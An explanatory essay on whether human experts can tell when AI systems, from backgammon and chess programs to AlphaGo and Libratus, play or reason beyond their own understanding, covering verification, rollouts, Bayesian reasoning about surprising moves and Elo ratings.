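# Whether human experts can recognise when AI systems exceed their own understanding

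## What it means to recognise a machine that knows more than you

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at backgammon, chess, shogi, Go and poker, and AI systems now also produce mathematical proofs, scientific designs and medical predictions that specialists did not arrive at themselves. Specialists still have to judge this work, often with little to rely on except what they already know. Whether they can tell when a machine exceeds their own understanding depends partly on the specialists and partly on the tests available to them. The oldest evidence dates back almost fifty years and comes from games, which have a clear winner.

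On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8, a backgammon program written by Hans Berliner at Carnegie-Mellon University, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match. In the final game, with the program leading the match 5–1, it rolled a double two and moved three of its rearmost pieces up to join two others on a single point. Barclay Cooke (1980), an expert player, called this very poor judgement in *The Computers*. He explained that the program was now 35 steps behind in the race, with five pieces stuck together and a home board that would soon have to break up. He would have kept a spare piece free to move. The program won the game, and with it the match, in a straight race. Cooke knew this when he wrote, but held that the result "in no way justifies its play", since the wrong play so often wins in backgammon.

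*Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) reports a very different reception for another move in the same game. The program played a five and a one in a way that surprised its programmers, and the experts watching applauded.

### Four achievements

An expert examining a machine's work can notice that it is unfamiliar, judge it good, establish that it is good by an external check, and understand why it is good. An external check is a test whose outcome does not depend on the expert's opinion, such as a game result, a measurement, or a machine-checked proof. Understanding why the work is good means being able to say why it works and use the reason in new cases. Each of the four can occur without the next, but they tend to occur together in a specialist's ordinary work, which is perhaps why people treat them as the same.

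People often notice that a machine is playing differently without approving of what it does. OpenAI Five, which played the team computer game Dota 2, would spend game money early on to revive a dead character immediately (a "buyback"), which human teams didn't usually do. Player.One reprinted a remark by Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about how its test games usually went: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose."

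The audience in Monte Carlo applauded without having tested the move, and the win was weak evidence for it. Berliner admitted that his program had the better of the dice. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had supplied some of its expert knowledge, had put its chances at 35 to 40 percent beforehand, so a win would not have been surprising even if several of its moves were poor. To settle the dispute over the double two, someone would have to play the position on many times with fresh dice, from the program's move and from Cooke's, and compare the scores. Cooke instead offered to give way if Danny Kleinman, whom he thought the finest analyst in the game, sided with the computer. Kleinman's opinion may well have been better than Cooke's, but it would not have tested the move.

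A tablebase is the clearest example of proof without understanding. It is a complete database of a game's endings that gives the perfect move in every position it covers. A player who looks up a move there can be certain that it is correct without understanding why.

### The expert's model and what lies beyond it

Cooke approached the position with his expert's model, the body of principles, patterns and expectations by which a specialist judges what is good in the field. Kazuki Kimura (木村, 2018), a professional player of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, describes such a model from the inside in *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence"). He explains that a professional looks at a position, forms a rough idea of who stands better, and narrows the choice to two or three moves, which he then works through. Long practice builds this sense of the whole board, which Kimura calls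 an ability to leave things out.

If that is right, a player's model of the game determines both which moves he considers and how he values them. A strategy lies beyond his model when he never considers it, or when he considers it but misjudges its value. For about twenty years, shogi players had built a solid castle around the king before attacking. The programs showed them that the side that attacks first, before the other has finished its castle, often comes out ahead. Kimura says that professionals now often admire moves they had intuitively thought could not exist.

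We can judge how far something lies beyond an expert's model by what it takes to convince the expert. Sometimes the expert would never have found it but sees its merit at once, as the spectators did with the five and the one.

An expert sometimes recognises that a machine knows more than he does only after an external check. Libratus, a poker program, played 120,000 hands against four professionals in 2017. Dong Kim, who did best of the four, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that most people use one or two bet sizes, while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15, including some he had thought made no sense in those situations before the match. The professionals studied the day's hands every night and never found a strategy that won consistently. Kim came to accept the bets, but he thought the scheme was too complicated for a person to carry out correctly, so he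 was still far from fully understanding it.

Sometimes the check does not settle the question for the expert, as happened with Cooke. It also happened with the Dota buybacks, though to a close observer rather than a professional player. OpenAI (2019) announced that its system had won two games in a row against OG, the world champion team. Irpan (2019), writing about the same match, allowed that early buybacks might have value but could not tell whether they made sense or the bot was "just playing weird", which he thought it did even when it won.

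A match result reflects everything a player does, and a strong player can keep a bad habit for years. Cooke and Irpan may have missed something good in the move, or they may have judged it correctly even though the result went against them. Only a test of the move itself could show which, so it would be unfair to call them obstinate.

### Hits, misses and what the anecdotes leave out

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals sort verdicts into a table of four cells, and it fits here without much forcing.

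| | Expert says it is better | Expert says it is no better, or a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine's work is better** | Hit | Miss |
| **Machine's work is wrong or ordinary** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A hit counts as recognition. It occurs when an expert correctly judges that the machine's output or ability is better than his own, whether or not he knows why. Hits alone don't measure his skill, because someone who praised every odd machine move would never miss a good one, yet his praise wouldn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. Measuring how well an expert discriminates requires knowing both how often he says "better" when it is true and how often he says it when it is false.

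Famous stories cannot show how often experts recognise that a machine knows more than they do, because almost all of them are about cases where the machine was right and somebody saw it, either at once or within hours. The 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 is one example. When an expert fails to see that the machine is right, there is usually no story to retell, because the player does not play the move or the doctor does not prescribe the drug, and the evidence that would have corrected them is never produced.

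Suppose a machine makes 200 suggestions, of which 40 are better than what the expert would have done. The expert accepts 20, including 10 of the good ones, and rejects the other 180. He has missed 30 of the 40 improvements. His record still looks respectable, because his colleagues test only the suggestions he accepted and find that half hold up. No one will discover what he missed unless someone tests the rejected suggestions too. Medical statisticians call this pattern verification bias.

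Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that finds a cancer on a scan where no human reader can see one. If the human readers' verdict is the answer key, the system is marked wrong. The patient may fall ill a year later, which would settle the matter, but only if someone goes back and compares, and Manheim doubts that anyone would. The problem is worse with treatment, because doctors who reject an unusual prescription as bad never learn what it would have done. These are thought experiments and don't show how often such things happen, but faulty answer keys are a real and old problem. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, reports that his program scored 66 percent on 77 problems from an instruction book, and adds that the answers in such books are quite often wrong. The program may therefore have lost some marks because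 the book's author was wrong, though Berliner had an interest in thinking so and does not say which problems were affected.

Misses come to light when contests continue whether or not the experts are persuaded. In 2005 Kimura lost to a shogi program, put it down to chance, and expected to win the next time. This was reasonable, because the program had obvious weaknesses and a professional could then give up a bishop and still have an even game against the machine. In 2014 he heard Hiroyuki Iida, a shogi professional turned computer scientist, say that a program could now beat professionals after giving up a rook. This puzzled Kimura, who thought professionals and programs were about level. But one program, Ponanza, won every one of its games in the official matches from 2013 on, and in 2017 it beat the reigning Meijin, the holder of one of the game's highest titles. Kimura now thinks that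 Ponanza had probably passed the professionals early in that run and that he had not wanted to admit it, though he suspects the true gap in 2014 was somewhere between his estimate and Iida's. His doubts were a correct rejection in 2005 and, by his own later account, a miss by 2014, though they probably felt much the same both times.

### Finding and checking

People can recognise work better than their own because judging a thing often takes much less skill than making it. A hard sudoku may take an evening to solve, but checking a finished one only means confirming that none of the 27 rows, columns and boxes repeats a digit. There are 181,440 different round trips through ten places and about 60 million billion through twenty, yet anyone can check that a proposed trip through twenty places stays within a given distance limit by adding up twenty numbers. In computer science, NP is the class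 of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof of this kind, one that a computer can check quickly. Nobody yet knows whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the question of P versus NP.

The advantage disappears when the claim changes from "this route is short enough" to "no route is shorter". Nobody can check that at a glance, because it is a claim about every other possible route. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the dates for a well-known case. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so his could be improved by at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. On 20 May 2004 they proved that his tour was the shortest, after a computation that would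 have taken a single machine about 85 years. For most of those fourteen months, its users knew that the tour was the best or very close to it, and for practical purposes a bound like that can be as good as a proof.

Most of what experts judge in a game is of the harder sort, because the claim that a move wins covers every reply the opponent could make. In shogi mating problems, the attacker gives check at every turn, leaving the defender so few replies that a person can go through them all. Kimura says that programs had overtaken people at these problems by 2005, while their opening and middle-game moves were still laughably bad. In the middle game nobody can go through all the replies, so professionals rely on their sense of the whole board. They therefore depend most on their model in the positions where they cannot easily find out that it is wrong.

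### Engines, self-play, language models and Lean

An engine is a program that plays or analyses a board game. Classical engines use search and evaluation. In search, the engine generates the legal moves, then the replies, then the replies to those, forming a tree of possibilities. Berliner puts the average number of moves in a chess position at about 35, which gives about 1.8 billion lines after three moves by each side. An engine cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some point and scores the positions it has reached with a formula called an evaluation function. It then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Television broadcasts of shogi show these scores on screen. In Kimura's example, a pawn is worth about 150 points, and 9,999 means a forced mate.

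In backgammon, the dice multiply the branches to more than 400 a turn, so BKG did not search and relied on evaluation alone. It used a formula of the form V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ, where each F measures a feature of the position, such as how well one side blocks the other, and each A is a weight that shifts slowly as the character of the game changes. People had supplied all of this knowledge, and the program still surprised them, so a surprising move need not depend on knowledge that humans lack.

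A machine's strange move is not necessarily a good one. Berliner describes what he calls the horizon effect, in which a chess program that looks only three half-moves ahead will throw away a pawn to give check, because the check delays the opponent's promotion of a pawn to a queen until just after the point where the search stops. Players who grew up with such programs had good reason to think a strange move was a blunder.

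Self-play trains a chess program without human knowledge beyond the rules. The program plays against itself and adjusts its evaluation towards whatever led to wins, so nothing in particular ties its play to the moves human players consider. According to Chessgames.com's match record, *AlphaZero - Stockfish (2017)*, DeepMind's AlphaZero, trained only by self-play, won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading classical engine, and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The chess writer Dana Mackenzie went through three of the wins and found that in each, AlphaZero had given up a piece for a return that did not fully appear until 15 or 20 moves later.

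Language models are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further, partly on problems whose answers a computer can check. They produce arguments and medical advice in ordinary language, as well as program code. An expert who reads their work has no running score to show how good it is, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one.

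In mathematics, one remedy is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules. Mathematicians can therefore take the machine-checked proofs of 2026 seriously before anyone has worked through them. But the checker certifies only the theorem as the code states it. Eurasia Review cites a caution from Anthropic, one of the companies that publish such proofs, that a successful check does not by itself establish that the formal statement captures the claim the mathematicians had in mind. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement and judge whether it does.

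## Telling an unfamiliar good move from a mistake

No tool like Lean exists to verify a move in the middle of a game of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of it than the other, and the value of a move may not be clear until a hundred moves later. Professionals had to judge such moves live in March 2016, when Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind.

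Many of them expected Lee to win. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, but according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, the result caused little alarm because AlphaGo's openings looked familiar and it made visible mistakes. The Verge's *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google’s DeepMind AI* reports that Lee himself predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. Hajin Lee, a professional player, gave the two equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

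AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March. Michael Redmond, who provided the English commentary and holds the top professional rank of nine dan, reviewed the game for the American Go E-Journal. He found AlphaGo's play "just plainly strong" rather than original. Move 102 clearly surprised Lee, but Redmond had expected it. He suspected that Lee had overlooked it because he was not yet treating AlphaGo like a top human player. Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports that, when asked about a computer beating a nine-dan professional, Redmond said it would probably happen again.

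### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the right-hand edge and AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Players normally stake out territory along the third and fourth lines. They usually object to pressing from the fifth because it leaves the opponent too much territory along the edge, as letranconghung explains in *Move 37*.

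The timing was also odd. Tsai (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google’s AI Play Go*, quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who was in Seoul and wrote that AlphaGo seemed to be abandoning a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply after he returned to the table.

People noticed at once that the move was unfamiliar, but they disagreed about how to judge it. Google Arts & Culture recounts that one commentator thought the move was original and checked his screens for an error. Some observers took it for a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Fan Hui found it strange at first and then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it. He had lost five games to AlphaGo, and may have been more willing than most to assume there was a reason for the move.

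Motherboard reported that Lee told the press conference later that day that AlphaGo had played a "near-perfect game" and that none of its moves had struck him as unreasonable. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Redmond called the game beautiful and innovative, and especially praised the opening, which he had not previously thought was AlphaGo's strong point. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was more careful, saying in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) that he was pleased AlphaGo had played surprising and beautiful moves, "according to the commentators".

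Most of this praise was for the game as a whole, and experts did not agree on why Lee had lost it. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean nine-dan, blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had only a minute for each move. Kim Myungwan, another nine-dan, was commenting for the American Go Association. A forum member who tuned in around move 150 reported in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* that Kim said Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting one particular fight.

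Later accounts give move 37 more importance than earlier ones did. Hassabis later called it the critical move that helped AlphaGo win, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

The day after the game, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) denied that the move had won the game by itself, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after it was played. It also explained that the stone had influence towards the centre and the upper side, so Lee felt obliged to answer above it. In the closing phase he had to build his wall on the second line, when it might otherwise have been on the fourth.

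More than three years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a later Go engine. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This is good evidence that the move was sound, but not proof, because KataGo also learned by self-play and could share some of AlphaGo's errors. The agreement also does not show that the move decided the game.

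### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Fan said in 2019 that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player choosing move 37. This figure is easily misread as AlphaGo's chance of winning with the move.

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A policy network had learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict which move a person would play next. A value network estimated how likely AlphaGo was to win from a given position. During a game, the policy network suggested moves, a search looked ahead from some of them, and the value network helped to score the positions the search reached. A move that people would hardly ever play had low priority at first, but the search could still try it, and AlphaGo would choose it if the lines of play that followed scored well enough.

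The one-in-ten-thousand probability came from the first kind of estimate. It measures how unusual move 37 was compared with the human play in the training games, and a terrible move could have received the same figure.

### Move 78

Lee lost the third game too, and with it the match. In the fourth, on 13 March, he played White and was behind for the first half. At move 78 he wedged a stone between black ones in the centre, AlphaGo answered it badly, and he went on to win. The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reported that Redmond called the move "really brilliant" that day and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li, one of China's leading players, reportedly called the move divine.

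Redmond had changed his mind by the next day. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work. He had gone over the key points with DeepMind's team after the game and again at breakfast, and the team was still trying to understand why AlphaGo had gone wrong.

Other players were reaching the same conclusion. On the day of the game, apetresc asked on a Go forum what would have happened if AlphaGo had replied one point to the right (*Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, 2016). Kim Myungwan had looked at this reply during his live commentary and found nothing that worked for White. An Younggil, an eight-dan professional who had praised the wedge, admitted that he had not seen the reply while watching, and afterwards posted what he thought was Black's strongest line.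 In the same forum thread, Solomon noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie, another top Chinese player, had both discussed the wedge in their broadcasts without covering that reply. So some of the admiration came from strong players who had not considered the refutation. KataGo's later analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports the critics, as it still gives Black a comfortable lead after the wedge.

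Lee said at the press conference that he had looked for another move and found none, and that the praise for this one puzzled him. Solomon at first called the wedge a sort of brilliant trick play, then withdrew this as disrespectful, because Lee had been looking for the best move and there was probably nothing better. Solomon's second view seems right, since a losing player may do well to choose a move that fails against perfect play if the refutation is hard to find and every other move is easier to refute. Redmond's first verdict was therefore right that the move enabled Lee to win, and wrong only if it meant that the move worked against the best reply.

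According to a contributor to the forum discussion, Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee's playing this move at less than one in ten thousand, almost the same figure Fan gave for move 37. The two moves were about equally strange by that measure, but KataGo's analysis supported move 37 and found an answer to Lee's move.

### AlphaGo's collapse

AlphaGo's next moves baffled the commentators. ZME Science (2016) reported that they would normally have called several of these moves mistakes but held back, because AlphaGo had already played extremely unusual moves and won. This time the moves were mistakes. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but only detected it around move 87. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes him clarifying that he meant the output of the value network, which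 was about 70 percent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. For about eight moves, AlphaGo's estimate would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Forum members disagreed about the cause. One suggested that AlphaGo had little earlier analysis of the position to draw on because it had rated the wedge so unlikely. AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on the reply. Another member doubted that more time on move 79 would have helped, since the estimate did not fall until several moves later. DeepMind had no ready explanation either. David Silver, the lead researcher, told beSUCCESS that it was hard to say when and where "holes in its knowledge" would occur in a program that learned from self-play, and that internal evaluations alone were a poor way to find them.

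### The dead stones of game 5

Two days later AlphaGo won the last game after what looked like another mistake. Google's report acknowledged that the early move "could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond identified it as move 48 and compared it to the mistake in game 4. Fan, who reviewed the match for DeepMind with the Chinese nine-dans Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, placed the apparent blunder at move 58. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) reports that their work was published in September, so they had six months to study the game.

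In *Challenge Match*, Fan explains that many live commentators had found a severe continuation for AlphaGo at move 58. AlphaGo instead made an exchange that killed its own group of stones. Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. AlphaGo's move 60 would have failed earlier in the game, but it worked now because the dead stones would have come back to life if Lee had tried to punish it. AlphaGo's estimate had passed 70 percent by move 68, and it reached 92 percent at move 144.

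Fan does not conclude that the exchange was good. He calls it foolish for a human looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game, but he insists that AlphaGo was not behind. He also suspects that Lee's unexpected gains made Lee too comfortable, which helps explain why he backed down at move 79 instead of extending into the centre. The steady estimate is some evidence, but it came from AlphaGo itself, and in game 4 the same kind of estimate had stayed high after a real mistake. AlphaGo's eventual win does not show whether the exchange was good, just as BKG's win did not settle the dispute over its double two.

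### Deep Blue and the rook move

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, had much less information to work with when he played IBM's Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. He had beaten an earlier version in Philadelphia the year before. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* notes that his improved results over that year were public knowledge, while IBM's team had prepared in secret. He lost the rematch 3½ to 2½, which Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* records as the first defeat of a reigning champion by a computer in a match at standard time controls.

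Kasparov won the first game. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records that on move 44 Deep Blue, in a hopeless position, moved its rook to the far end of the board. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and the game ended. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's three designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that because of a bug, the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. This account, reported by Chess Daily News, dates from fifteen years after the match, but Campbell was in a position to know.

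How Kasparov interpreted the rook move is less certain. Silver argued that it shook him because he mistook such counterintuitive play for a sign of superior intelligence. Boyd, who retells the story, adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play.

The story has also been confused with another one. Klint Finley notes that accounts differ on whether the move that aroused Kasparov's suspicions came in game 1 or game 2. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired an incredibly refined move, "defending while ahead" to cut out any counterplay. Seirawan can hardly have meant the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing badly when it played it. His description fits game 2, which Deep Blue won.

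In that game Deep Blue played quietly where people expected a computer to take what it could. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* explains one of the ideas involved. A rook can attack along an open file, which is a column of the board with no pawns in the way. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had taught the programmers that it can be better to mass pieces behind a closed file and choose later when to open it, so they rewrote the program to do this. The threat of opening the file kept Kasparov on the defensive.

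Kasparov and many others thought the play too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a person had intervened during the game. Kasparov judged the chess well but could not believe that the machine had produced it. No evidence of intervention has been found. A human grandmaster had contributed to the move beforehand, through the program's code. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, project leader C. J. Tan said that Kasparov had prepared for a computer, whereas the team had programmed Deep Blue to play like a grandmaster.

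Kasparov resigned the second game when, according to later analysis, he could have drawn by checking the white king indefinitely with his queen. He may have assumed that a machine that had outplayed him all day would not have left him such a chance. The resignation is documented, but this explanation is a guess about his state of mind.

Writers disagree about which game unsettled Kasparov. The Conversation says the second, from which he "never recovered", and Silver points to the first. The Independent's *Chess* names the fifth, in which Deep Blue let a white pawn advance to become a queen and moved its own king up the board, reaching a draw by perpetual check. In the sixth game Kasparov fell into a known opening trap. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that he played about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue, which supports the view that something unsettled him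 but does not show which move did.

### Surprise and track record

When a machine's move looks bad to an expert, he has two pieces of evidence, his own judgement and the machine's past performance. An example with invented numbers shows how much the machine's past performance matters. In this example, 5 percent of good moves and 90 percent of bad moves look bad to the expert. He watches 10,000 moves by each of two machines, one that makes good moves 98 percent of the time and one that makes them 70 percent of the time.

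| | Plays well 98% of the time | Plays well 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Good moves that look bad** | 490 of 9,800 | 350 of 7,000 |
| **Bad moves that look bad** | 180 of 200 | 2,700 of 3,000 |
| **Chance that a bad-looking move is good** | 490 / 670, about 73% | 350 / 3,050, about 11% |

The expert is equally skilled in both columns, and the move may look equally bad to him in each, but he should still lean towards the first machine and against the second.

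If p is the share of the machine's moves that are good, the general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

P(good | looks bad) = 0.05p / (0.05p + 0.90(1 − p)).

A bad move is 18 times as likely as a good one to look bad to this expert, so when a move looks bad to him, the odds that it is good fall by a factor of 18. For the stronger machine, they start at 49 to 1 and end at about 2.7 to 1. They end at even for a machine that plays well about 95 percent of the time, and if a machine plays well less often than that, he should trust his own judgement.

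Opinion in Seoul changed roughly as this calculation suggests. Before the match, professionals had seen AlphaGo make mistakes against Fan, and a strange move would have looked like another. By game 4 it had beaten Lee three times, so the commentators hesitated to call its bad moves bad. Their hesitation was reasonable, but these moves really were bad, as are 180 of the 670 bad-looking moves in the left-hand column.

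The calculation has two weak points, and game 4 exposed one of them. The 98 percent is an average over all positions, but mistakes can cluster in certain kinds of position. If a machine plays well only half the time in one kind of position, a bad-looking move there has about a 5 percent chance of being good, whatever the machine's overall record. Silver's remark about holes implies that even the builders didn't know which positions those were. A bug like Deep Blue's, which made it pick a move at random, is an extreme case, because the machine's earlier play is no guide to whether a random move is good.

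The other weak assumption is that 5 percent of good moves look bad to the expert. An expert's error rate on human moves may be a poor guide to his error rate on a machine whose good moves are often beyond his understanding. If 20 percent of the stronger machine's good moves looked bad to him, the chance that a bad-looking move was good would rise from 73 to about 92 percent. When Fan later annotated the games AlphaGo played against itself, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, he assured readers that one such move was not a misprint and said he would come back to explain it.

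### What the Go players had in their favour

Go is unusually well suited to this sort of judgement because every stone is visible and professionals have established ways of analysing a position. Nie Weiping, a veteran Chinese professional, used one of these on the opening of game 5. He mentally removed four white stones and four black ones, which left the balance about the same. The remaining black stones were plainly badly placed, so he concluded that AlphaGo had judged the exchange correctly. Fan had never imagined anything like move 40 in the same game, but once he saw it he could explain that this single jump loosely connected White's groups on both sides and began to enclose the centre. Both experts found a reason without any explanation from the machine.

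They also had time to study the games and could discuss them with other players. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* recounts that Lee and a group of colleagues discussed strategy until six in the morning after game 2. Lyons quotes a report that Lee was again reviewing with top players well into the night before game 4. An Younggil missed the reply to the wedge while watching and found it afterwards.

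Asking a colleague can help more than looking at the move again oneself. In the invented example, if a second expert with the same error rates also thinks the stronger machine's move is bad, the chance that it is good drops from 73 percent to about 13 percent. But this holds only if the two experts make errors independently. Players who learned the same rule about the third and fourth lines would probably all have misjudged move 37, so consulting more of them would have added little.

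Lee could also apply what he learned about AlphaGo in one game to the next, because DeepMind used the same version throughout the match, according to a member of the forum discussion of game 2. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that when Lee was asked about AlphaGo's weaknesses after that game, he said he had obviously not found them. After game 4, he said in DW that AlphaGo had more difficulty playing Black and responded badly to unexpected moves. He then asked to play Black himself in game 5 because he wanted to show that he could win that way too. He lost, and because AlphaGo played White, the match did not further test his idea that it was weaker with Black.

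Each game also produced a result within hours, which corrected opinions of AlphaGo's general strength better than commentary could have. The result was a worse guide to individual moves. Lee's win made the wedge look sound to people who had not found the answer to it, and Redmond changed his mind only after a night of analysis.

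## What winning shows and what it leaves hidden

Since the early 1990s, backgammon players have been able to get results for single moves as well as whole games, partly because of TD-Gammon, an IBM program.

### TD-Gammon and the opening slot

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how he trained the program. TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes in a position and puts out four estimates, one each for an ordinary win and a double-value win by either side. It learned by self-play from random settings, always choosing the move with the best estimate. After each move the training procedure shifted the earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. The rule for the network's weights w was

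w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Here Y is an estimate, α sets the size of the step, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate for position k fastest. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far back in the game a correction reaches. The first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, whereas people usually need 50 or 60.

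Given only the number of pieces on each point, such a network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that played champions also received Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions of the board, so they used some human knowledge.

In late 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games to three leading players, including former world champions Bill Robertie and Paul Magriel. A later version lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and the next lost one point over 40 games to Robertie, who trailed until the last game. The *TD-Gammon* page on Kris Yotam's wiki adds a 100-game series in 1998, which the world champion won by 8 points. Every game is worth at least one point, so between equal players the standard deviation of the score is at least six points over 40 games and ten over 100.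 The last two results therefore show that TD-Gammon was close to the champions but can't show who was better. Short matches can mislead. BKG won in Monte Carlo, but Robertie estimated that it would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against the best players.

The opening moves could be tested better. With a first roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had for thirty years used the 1 to "slot", moving a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent could often hit this lone piece and send it all the way back, but if he missed, the player could quickly build a strong block. TD-Gammon used the 1 to split its two rearmost pieces instead. A computer can compare the two plays with a rollout, playing several thousand games from each position and averaging the results. The same kind of test would have settled the dispute over BKG's double two.

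Robertie published TD-Gammon's rollout of the two plays in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* in 1992, and the split did better. A few top players tried the split and won some notable tournaments, and others followed. According to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

TD-Gammon played both sides of its own rollouts, which makes the evidence circular. This problem is less serious than it looks, because the dice and the rules decide each game, and many of the program's errors affect both candidate moves about equally and cancel out. Players had also found that rollouts by a much weaker commercial program were reliable in most ordinary positions, though less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. But if a program plays one kind of position badly, its rollouts will undervalue the moves that lead there. The tournament successes were a small, separate check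 on the split.

A rollout also overturned a move that nobody had questioned. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made the obvious play, which three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon later recommended using two of the fours to move his back pieces from the 21 point to the 17 point, which players thought was a worse place to defend from. The rollout put this play nearly a tenth of a point ahead of Sylvester's. Most experts accepted it because of the numbers, and afterwards concluded from this and similar results that the 17 point was better than they had realised.

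Kit Woolsey, one of backgammon's most respected analysts, went through dozens of TD-Gammon's games and had a computer roll out every difficult decision. He wrote to Tesauro that TD-Gammon's positional judgement was "far better than mine", and claimed an advantage only in small technical areas.

### Ratings above the human range

Games without dice need fewer trials, and their players usually summarise results with Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results, that predicts the score between two players. If player A has rating Ra and player B has Rb, A's expected score per game is

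E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. For a 400-point lead the exponent is −1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The last column below assumes that there are no draws.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Expected score over 100 games | Chance of winning all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **400** | 0.91 | 91 | less than 0.01% |
| **800** | 0.990 | 99 | 37% |
| **1,200** | 0.999 | 99.9 | 90% |

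A program that beats the best human 100–0 almost certainly leads by more than 400 rating points. But that score is only about two and a half times as likely with a 1,200-point lead as with an 800-point one, so it hardly distinguishes a very strong engine from a far stronger one. Estimates also become unstable as scores approach 100%. Over a hundred games, an extra half point raises the estimated lead by three or four points if the players are level, but by about 120 if the score is already 99 out of 100.

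To measure strength above the human range, programmers play machines against each other and link the results in a chain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* for KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had beaten four of the world's top thirty professionals 20–0. That record alone shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that ELF would win at least 83 percent of such games, a lead of about 280 rating points. Wang and colleagues assumed that ELF would win 90 percent of games against the best human, who was rated 3,845, and used games between programs to estimate KataGo's rating from there. In one link of the chain, KataGo playing without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older version of itself that did search, which put it a little over 820 points below that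 version.

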